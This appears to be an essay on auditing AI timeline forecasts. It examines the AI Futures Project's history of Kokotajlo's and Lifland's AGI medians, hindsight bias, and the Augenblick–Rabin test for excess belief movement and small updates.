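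Anonymising entries makes shared sources harder to detect. If three forecasters each spoke to the same researcher and each multiplied their odds by 1.3, a reader who assumes three separate sources will multiply the odds by about 2.2. A trusted third party could solve this by keeping a list of the names and giving each source a code. All three entries would then cite "source 14". But the more entries share a code, the easier it is to identify the source.

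She can also seal the full entry by writing it with all the names, adding a long random string, and publishing a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from the combined text. Any later change to the text would give a different code. Without the random string, a reader could try the names of likely researchers until one produced the right code. When the researcher has left the company or agrees to be named, she can release the entry and the string, and anyone can confirm that she wrote the entry before the hash appeared.

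Until she opens a sealed entry, readers can check only that she wrote something. She might also seal one entry that credits the researcher and another that dismisses him, then open whichever looks better in 2030. To prevent this, she should number her sealed entries publicly and commit to opening all of them by a stated date. Even then, she can prove only what she wrote, and readers still have to trust that the conversation took place.

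## Auditing the public record of AI timeline forecasts

Nobody kept a log like this while the best-known AI timeline forecasts were changing fastest. The nearest thing is a history that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published on 27 January 2026, in an AI Futures Project post correcting newspaper reports. It lists Kokotajlo's median date for AGI from 2018 onwards and Lifland's from 2021, and quotes many of the original statements. The group published it voluntarily and labelled its guesses, and Lifland admitted where he had forgotten his reasons. Readers can see most of the history's faults only because the group included the evidence for them.

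### The two histories

Kokotajlo's history has 15 dated forecasts, several of which repeat the same year.

| Date of forecast | Median | Recorded reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | First entry |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | None |
| November 2020 | 2030 | None |
| August 2021 and early 2022 | 2029 | None |
| December 2022 | 2027 | He had joined OpenAI |
| Four entries, November 2023 to January 2025 | 2027 | No change |
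| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, and a slowdown in pretraining |
| April 2025 | 2028 | No change |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress slower than in AI 2027 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | None |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. In their "benchmarks and gaps" argument, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would master a set of research tasks, then added time for the differences between those tasks and real work.

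Lifland's history has nine forecasts, and he gives more reasons.

| Date of forecast | Median | Change | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | – | Thought people in AI were biased towards short timelines |
| July 2022 | 2050 | 10 years earlier | Had underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | 12 years earlier | Forgotten, but probably fast progress such as GPT-4, and perhaps an update by Cotra |
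| Mid-2024 | 2035 | 3 years earlier | Forgotten, but partly time spent with people who had shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | 3 years earlier | Early versions of the group's model, and high scores on RE-Bench |
| April 2025 | 2031 | 1 year earlier | Two versions of the model, adjusted for possible errors |
| July 2025 | 2033 | 2 years later | Corrections to the model, and "downlift" |
| November 2025 | 2035 | 2 years later | First results from a new model |
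| January 2026 | January 2035 | 6 months earlier | The new model's output, with adjustments |

"Downlift" presumably refers to METR's finding from that month that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers. The entry doesn't define the word, and a reader in ten years might not guess its meaning.

### Turning old statements into medians

Most of the original statements gave only a year. The group plotted a bare year as the middle of that year, so "2030" became 2030.5. This is a sensible rule, and the error for any one entry is at most about six months. The error in the change between two forecasts can be twice as large. A move from "2027" to "2028" is plotted as one year, but it could be a single day, from 31 December to 1 January, or nearly two years.

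The rule can also make a forecast appear to change when it didn't. In August 2025 Kokotajlo gave the end of 2029, which the group plotted as 2030.0. In November he wrote "around 2030", which it plotted as 2030.5. The end of 2029 is also around 2030, so his forecast may not have changed. Lifland's half-year shift in January 2026 has the same weakness, because his forecast went from "2035", with no month, to "January 2035".

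Forecasts given only as years can also hide changes. Kokotajlo's median appears to stay at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, but in February 2024 he wrote that a 50% chance of AGI was about three years away, which points to early 2027. A reader can't tell whether his median held steady for those two years or moved back and forth within 2027.

Kokotajlo's two oldest entries took more guesswork because he had not stated a median. In 2018, on Metaculus, he gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. The group thought this "maybe means something like 2070 median". In early 2020 he raised the chance to 40%, which the group interpreted as a median of 2050.

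Converting his forecast of 30% by 2040 into a median requires a guess about the years after 2040. If he thought AI had the same chance of reaching human level every year until it did, the median is about 2061. If he also thought there was a 40% chance it would never happen, the median is about 2075. The group's 2070 is reasonable, but so is any other date between those two.

This matters because the graph shows a drop of 20 years between the two entries, but Kokotajlo only raised one probability by ten points, which multiplied his odds by about 1.6. If the yearly chance were constant, the same ten points would move the median by about 14 years.

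His next drop, from 2050 to 2030, coincides with a change in the event he was forecasting. In November 2020 he wrote that he had "something like 50% chance that the point of no return will happen by 2030". He meant, roughly, the time after which people can no longer do much about how advanced AI turns out. That could come well before AGI, for instance if one company or government already had an unbeatable lead. If he expected AGI five years after the point of no return, his AGI median was nearer 2035.

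Those two drops make up 40 of the 43 years by which his median fell between 2018 and December 2022. One is based on a guessed curve and the other on a different event. He certainly came to expect AGI much sooner, since he later said that his median was 2029 when he wrote a story in August 2021. But the graph doesn't reliably show when he changed his mind or by how much each time.

Other entries are also for slightly different events than TED-AI. Kokotajlo's November 2023 figure is for AI that could automate 99% of fully remote jobs, and his April 2025 figure is for the "intelligence explosion". Lifland's 2021 entry is for transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. He described that forecast as roughly the same as Holden Karnofsky's. His July 2022 entry may also be for transformative AI. The differences may be small, but nobody can correct for them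 without knowing how far apart in time the forecasters expected these events to be.

The figure of 2029 for August 2021 is also a recollection. The quotation behind it begins "When I wrote this story", and the group also uses the passage for December 2022, so he apparently wrote it more than a year after the story. In it, he says only that his timelines had since "shortened somewhat". The figure of 2027 for December 2022 is supported by his remark in February 2025 that his median had been 2027 since 2022.

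The explanation for that change also depends on when Kokotajlo joined OpenAI, and the sources disagree. According to the group's note, he arrived in late 2022, but in a quotation in the entry just above, he says early 2022. A dated log entry would have settled the matter. If he arrived early in the year with a median of 2029, several months of inside information may have brought it down to 2027, but if he arrived just before the change, he had seen much less.

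### Where the reasons are missing

Lifland's record of his reasons is weakest for the period when his view changed most. Between July 2022 and mid-2024, his median moved 15 years earlier, from 2050 to 2035, and he no longer remembers exactly why. His five later changes all have recorded reasons and total 8.5 years. They partly cancelled out, so his median in January 2026 was within six months of where it had been in mid-2024.

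Counting in years exaggerates this somewhat. When a median is decades away, a modest change in probability can move it a long way, as Kokotajlo's ten-point change did. The move to 2038 cut Lifland's remaining wait by 45%, the move to 2035 cut it by 21%, and the documented move to 2032 cut it by 28%. By this measure, the documented three-year move is larger than the forgotten three-year move to 2035, but the forgotten move to 2038 is still much the largest.

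It was a large change in probability too. In July 2022 Lifland gave about a 20% chance by 2036. His median in January 2024 was 2038, so his chance by 2036 must have been below 50%, but probably not far below. If it was 45%, his odds had more than tripled. An update that large deserves a better explanation than "probably faster progress than expected".

The second forgotten change matters more for deference. The people with shorter timelines may have told Lifland things he didn't know, he may have given weight to their beliefs, or he may have got used to hearing earlier dates. In 2021 he had discounted the views of such people because those who go into AI and AI safety are selected for short timelines. He doesn't mention in his history that he dropped this discount in 2024, and if he still applied it, the people around him must have been very persuasive.

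Kokotajlo's median changed eight times. The history includes a clear reason for two of the changes, an event that may explain two more, and no reason for the other four. One of those events is a conversation with Greenblatt, which Kokotajlo mentioned in August 2025 when he gave his new median of the end of 2029. This was a year and a half later than his April median, but he didn't say the conversation had caused the change. In July, Lifland had also moved his forecast later after correcting the group's model, and the same corrections may also have led Kokotajlo to change his.

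His February 2025 explanation is the most informative in his history. He wrote that Lifland and Jurkovic's argument had convinced him, but that it had probably done so because events like the pretraining slowdown had already shaped his intuitions. An auditor who credited the whole one-year change to the argument would overlook his doubt that the argument alone changed his mind.

Lifland gives much better reasons from December 2024, when the group had a model whose output he could compare with his own view, but he rarely says how much each reason contributed. For example, the July 2025 entry gives two reasons for a two-year change without dividing the years between them. In April 2025, the two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, and he chose 2030. When Lifland and colleagues looked back in August 2026, they mentioned only an output of December 2028.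 His adjustment was about a year and a half from that date, but about three years from the 2027 median.

### Why memory cannot fill the gaps

Research on hindsight bias suggests that asking the forecasters to think harder about what happened won't work well as a remedy. People who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it.

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, studied this using President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Before he left, they asked people for the probability of various outcomes, such as his meeting Chairman Mao or declaring the trip a success, without mentioning that there would be a memory test. Afterwards they asked the same people to recall the probabilities they had given and to say which events they thought had happened.

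The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence later reported that, for events they believed had happened, 84% of the people who had waited three to six months remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had. If their memories had been inaccurate but unbiased, we would expect about half to err in that direction. The figure measures how common the bias was, not how large. *Looking Backward And Forward* (Bernstein, 2016) reports that people who had thought a meeting with Mao unlikely later recalled thinking it likely.

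In an overview, Blank and colleagues treat this distortion of memory as a core form of hindsight bias and mention that Fischhoff also found it for newly learned facts. In related experiments, people who knew an outcome overestimated what they would have known without that knowledge, and were largely unaware that it had affected them. A forecaster may therefore fail to ignore what she has learned since, even if she sincerely tries.

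Knowing how AI has progressed since a forecast may affect how the forecaster remembers it, even though AGI has not arrived and so no outcome can pull the memory towards the right date. When Lifland looked back from January 2026, everyone knew that GPT-4 had been important, and he named it as a probable reason for his move to 2038. It may well have been, but it is also the first reason that anyone else would suggest, so his account would be the same whether he was remembering or guessing. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain their own choices by giving the reasons that others would suggest.

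A forecaster's current view can also distort her memory of an earlier one. Kokotajlo recalled his 2029 median after his timelines had shortened, so his actual median in August 2021 may have been later. His written forecast from November 2020 gave 50% by 2030, which is some evidence against this because it shows he was already thinking about similar dates.

In his 2026 interview with AXRP, Lifland recalled that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median for AGI, "or maybe superintelligence", when they began writing the scenario. Kokotajlo wrote in February 2024 and again in January 2025 that 2027 was his median for AGI, which settles the question. Kokotajlo also remarked that things had gone "mostly as I expected". Hindsight bias could easily produce such a remark, but readers can check it against the story he published in August 2021 instead of relying on his memory.

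Lifland no longer remembers why he made some of the changes to his forecast, and the best hope of recovering his reasons is to find messages or notes from those months. His 2038 figure comes from a survey at one of the group's workshops, so the number itself is probably reliable. If he finds no record of his reasons, the honest choice is to leave his entry as he wrote it.

### Changing the statistic or the condition

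An auditor also has to check that two forecasts measure the same thing. By the group's account, The Washington Post in January 2026 compared the scenario's year, 2027, which was an older mode, with Kokotajlo's new median of December 2030. That comparison suggests a delay of about three and a half years. Measured from the median he gave in April 2025, the delay was about two and a half years, so nearly a third of the apparent delay came from comparing a mode with a median.

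The articles were right that the forecasts had moved later. Lifland's median had moved by three and a half years over the same period, from 2031 to January 2035. The group's stronger complaint was that Inc., The Guardian and the Daily Mirror had implied it was confident of some milestone in 2027, when it never had been. It has since added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the foreword of AI 2027.

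The scenario's title made the confusion likely. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the team made few changes to its dates even as its forecasts developed. That is understandable for a story, but it meant that the group's best-known year was one year earlier than its lead author's median at publication.

After the articles appeared, the group changed its website's default run from one with Lifland's parameters to one with Kokotajlo's. The change makes the site clearer, but someone who checks a January article against it will find a different date and may blame the journalist for the wrong mistake. An auditor therefore needs saved copies of both the article and the site.

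The group's own forecasts have a more serious fault. In August 2026, the group began to assume consistently that governments wouldn't slow AI development, and admitted that it hadn't thought much about the question before. It hasn't said which of its older forecasts made that assumption.

The difference could be larger than many of the changes in the tables. Suppose a forecaster gives TED-AI a 50% chance by the end of 2030 if nobody slows it down. She also thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would reduce this to 10%. Her forecast of what will actually happen is:

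0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%

If she published 38% in April and 50% in August, her odds would have risen by a factor of 1.6 without any news about AI. Some of the small move towards earlier dates in August may have come from the new condition, but only for authors who had previously allowed for slowdowns.

The group chose the new condition because it thought such forecasts would be more informative, and a forecast of technical progress is easier to compare with measurements. But the group also edited its older supplementary materials to match. A later reader who sees only the edited text could conclude that the forecasts had always assumed no slowdown. A dated note beside the old text would have prevented this.

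The AI Futures Project's two timelines updates after the January history are dated 2 April and 16 August. The project changed its forecasts again in the Q3.5 update, which followed METR's report on Anthropic. That update states the no-slowdown condition, so it is comparable with August's on that point. It is harder to add to the table of medians, because it emphasises a different milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, and gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. That range is consistent with a median around the start of 2028, but an auditor shouldn't enter that date under anyone's name.

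### A test that needs no outcome

An auditor can detect some faults from the forecasts alone, without knowing when AGI will arrive. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) derives a test from the fact that a rational forecaster who keeps changing her mind should, on average, also become more certain.

The test needs a series of probabilities that a forecaster gave for one fixed event, such as AC by the end of 2030. If her current probability is p, her uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero when she is certain either way. Her movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

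The proof takes one line of algebra. If she goes from p to q, then:

movement − fall in uncertainty = (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

If she is rational, she expects today that q will equal p on average. A forecaster who says 40% but expects to say 45% next month should say 45% now. The average of p − q is therefore zero, and so is the average of the whole expression.

In a 2019 draft, Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who forecasts whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. She starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, for a total movement of 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. Each happens half the time, so her average movement is 3/16, the same as her initial uncertainty.

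Now take an invented forecaster whose probability for AC by the end of 2030 goes from 50% to 40%, then 25%, then 45%.

| Step | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 40% | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| 40% to 25% | 0.0225 | 0.0525 | −0.0300 |
| 25% to 45% | 0.0400 | −0.0600 | 0.1000 |
| Total | 0.0725 | 0.0025 | 0.0700 |

Her forecast moved 29 times as much as the fall in her uncertainty would justify. She changed her mind a good deal but ended almost as unsure as she began. The excess comes from the last step, when she took back most of what she had concluded earlier.

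If someone deletes the two middle entries, leaving only 50% and 45%, movement and the fall in uncertainty both equal 0.0025, and the fault no longer shows. This match isn't evidence of good forecasting, because the two values are equal for any single step from 50%. Their difference is a multiple of 2p − 1, where p is the forecast before the step, and that is zero when p is 50%.

Missing entries don't make a rational forecaster look irrational. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who reports only some of her beliefs looks the same as someone who received her information in larger batches, and the equality still holds on average. Missing entries can only hide real swings. For example, a history with only Lifland's medians for mid-2024 and November 2025 would show 2035 both times and miss his move to 2031 in between.

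### Why one series proves little

The equality holds on average, so a single series can miss it widely by chance. The invented forecaster may have responded correctly to a discouraging report, and again when it turned out to be wrong. Under Augenblick and Rabin's simplest bound, a series that starts at 50% needs a total movement above 5 to reject rationality at the usual 5% level. A refinement lowers this to 2.69. They prove that the true limit is below about 2.07 and suspect from simulations that it is near 1.31. The movement in the example is 0.0725, far below all of these values.

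Even the lowest of these limits, 1.31, is hard to reach. Each swing between 30% and 70% adds 0.16, so a forecaster would need about eight swings. If she updated four times a year, she would have to reverse herself every quarter for two years.

A single series with too little movement proves even less. Suppose AC doesn't arrive, and a forecaster lowers her probability of AC by the end of 2030 from 50% to zero in 50 steps of one percentage point. Her uncertainty falls by 0.25, but her movement is only 0.005. She may still be rational, because she would have raised her probability sharply if AC had arrived. Forecasts with a deadline often follow this pattern, falling a little with each month that passes without the event.

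The test becomes useful when there are many series. Augenblick and Rabin suggest averaging the differences across forecasts, as long as the total movement is at least 3. Each ten-point update adds 0.01, so reaching 3 takes about 300 updates. When they applied the test to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved unusually much on one question tended to do so on others. On Betfair, a large betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were close to equal after they removed very rapid price changes.

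Careless reporting can't easily explain the 20% excess movement. In their simulations, small random errors added little movement, and rounding to the nearest 5% usually changed it only slightly, up or down. To produce the whole 20%, errors around a true belief of 50% would have to spread over a range nearly 50 points wide. People who overreact to news or forget their starting point should show excess movement, while people who underreact should show too little.

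Pooling AI forecasters would be harder, because the test treats the series as independent. If a hundred people all lower their probabilities after one METR result and raise them again after the next, their forecasts are closer to one series than to a hundred. An auditor could reduce the problem by including questions about many subjects, but the result would then describe the forecasters' general habits, and they might handle AI timelines differently.

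### Why the medians can't be tested this way

The January history consists almost entirely of medians, and how much a shift in a median means depends on how widely the forecaster's beliefs are spread. A two-year shift is a major change of mind for someone who was nearly sure that AGI would arrive between 2029 and 2032, but a trivial one for someone whose distribution runs from 2027 to 2080. Augenblick and Rabin prove a strong version of this for averages, showing that any series of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational forecaster if we don't know how widely her beliefs are spread. If she also publishes the variance of her distribution, a version of the test works again, because the expected movement in the average equals the expected fall in variance.

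Medians have another problem, which is that a rational forecaster can expect hers to move in a particular direction. Suppose she will learn tomorrow when AC arrives, and she gives 60% to 2028 and 40% to 2040. Her median is 2028 today and will be either 2028 or 2040 tomorrow, so she expects it to average nearly 2033. She still should not change it now.

A forecaster's median can also move just because time passes, which an auditor could mistake for a change of mind. Suppose a forecaster gives AC a 21% chance of arriving in 2027 or 2028 and spreads the rest over later years as in the first table of AC probabilities, which puts her median in 2032. If 2028 ends without AC and she has learned nothing else, she rescales the remaining 79% to 100%, and her median moves to 2034.

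A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether a year of data should reduce its uncertainty about when AC will arrive. Someone from the group replied that it should on average, "or else we're messing something up", but that the uncertainty could easily increase. This is right, and the group could test it by tracking the same few probabilities from one update to the next.

The oldest entries are the best suited to the test because they give successive probabilities for the same event. Kokotajlo's probability of human-level AI by 2040 went from 30% to 40%, and Lifland's figure for 2036 went from a little over 10% to about 20%. Both forecasters' uncertainty rose, so their movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty. One step from each man proves nothing, but ten more figures from each for the same event would give an auditor usable data. The group converted Kokotajlo's probabilities into medians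 to fit them on a graph. With every future update, it could easily publish the probability of TED-AI by the end of 2028, 2030 and 2035, keeping the condition attached to the forecasts unchanged. A reader of the April update asked for almost exactly this.

### Small, frequent updates

The size and frequency of a forecaster's updates may indicate her skill before any outcome is known. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 people who forecast geopolitical events in a four-year tournament. Half of the 481 questions lasted less than about three months. The typical participant gave one forecast per question and then updated it once, by about 20 percentage points.

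The researchers grouped people by how often and how much they updated, then measured their accuracy on a separate set of questions using Brier scores. These range here from 0 (best) to 2, so always saying 50% gives a score of 0.5.

| | Small updates | Large updates |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.292 | 0.374 |
| Infrequent | 0.394 | 0.432 |

People who made small updates were more accurate from their first forecast and had less to correct. Frequent updaters started out no more accurate than the rest but improved as the question went on. Re-entering an old forecast without changing it was associated with slightly lower accuracy.

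Small updates were mainly a sign that someone's earlier forecast had been good, which doesn't imply that forecasters should shrink their updates. Most participants had moved slightly too little. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's last forecasts as if each update had been up to 30% smaller, accuracy fell by as much as 4%. Making the updates 20–30% larger improved accuracy by 0.3%.

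The same forecasters showed too much movement on Augenblick and Rabin's test, except for those who made small updates. This is compatible with the finding that most people moved too little, because the recalculation behind that finding scored only each person's last forecast. Someone who goes from 50% to 80%, back to 40% and then to 70% before the event happens has moved too much overall and still ended too low.

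A randomised comparison gives some evidence on whether smaller updates improve accuracy. About half the participants received an hour of training, which covered base rates and how to combine sources but didn't tell them to make small updates. Their updates were 12% smaller on average than those of untrained participants, and their forecasts were more accurate. The smaller updates account for an estimated 29% of the training's benefit, with a wide margin of error.

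Atanasov and colleagues suggest using these patterns to judge forecasters when results are far off, as with new technologies. Their evidence gives weaker support for doing this with AI timelines, because their participants forecast events a few months away and could see how earlier questions had turned out. An AI forecaster might update often and in small steps for ten years around a date that is badly wrong. The January history couldn't support the comparison anyway, because it gives changes in years and omits any that the forecasters didn't write down.

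Small adjustments to a model's output differ from small updates to one's own forecast. Atanasov and colleagues cite research on business forecasting by Fildes and others in which experts' small adjustments to statistical forecasts made them worse, while larger ones helped. One possible reason is that people know why they made their own earlier forecast but not why a model produced its number. Kokotajlo's one-month adjustment of August 2026 was a small adjustment to a model's output. He knows the group's model far better than a sales manager knows a statistical package, but a month is so small compared with the uncertainty in his forecast that nobody will be able to tell whether the adjustment helped.

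Some news deserves a large update. The researchers warn that their results may not carry over to fields where a few announcements contain most of the information, such as clinical drug trials. METR's report on Anthropic was such an announcement for the AI Futures Project, and a small update would have been wrong. But a forecaster who meets several surprises that large in a year should suspect that her original ranges were too narrow.
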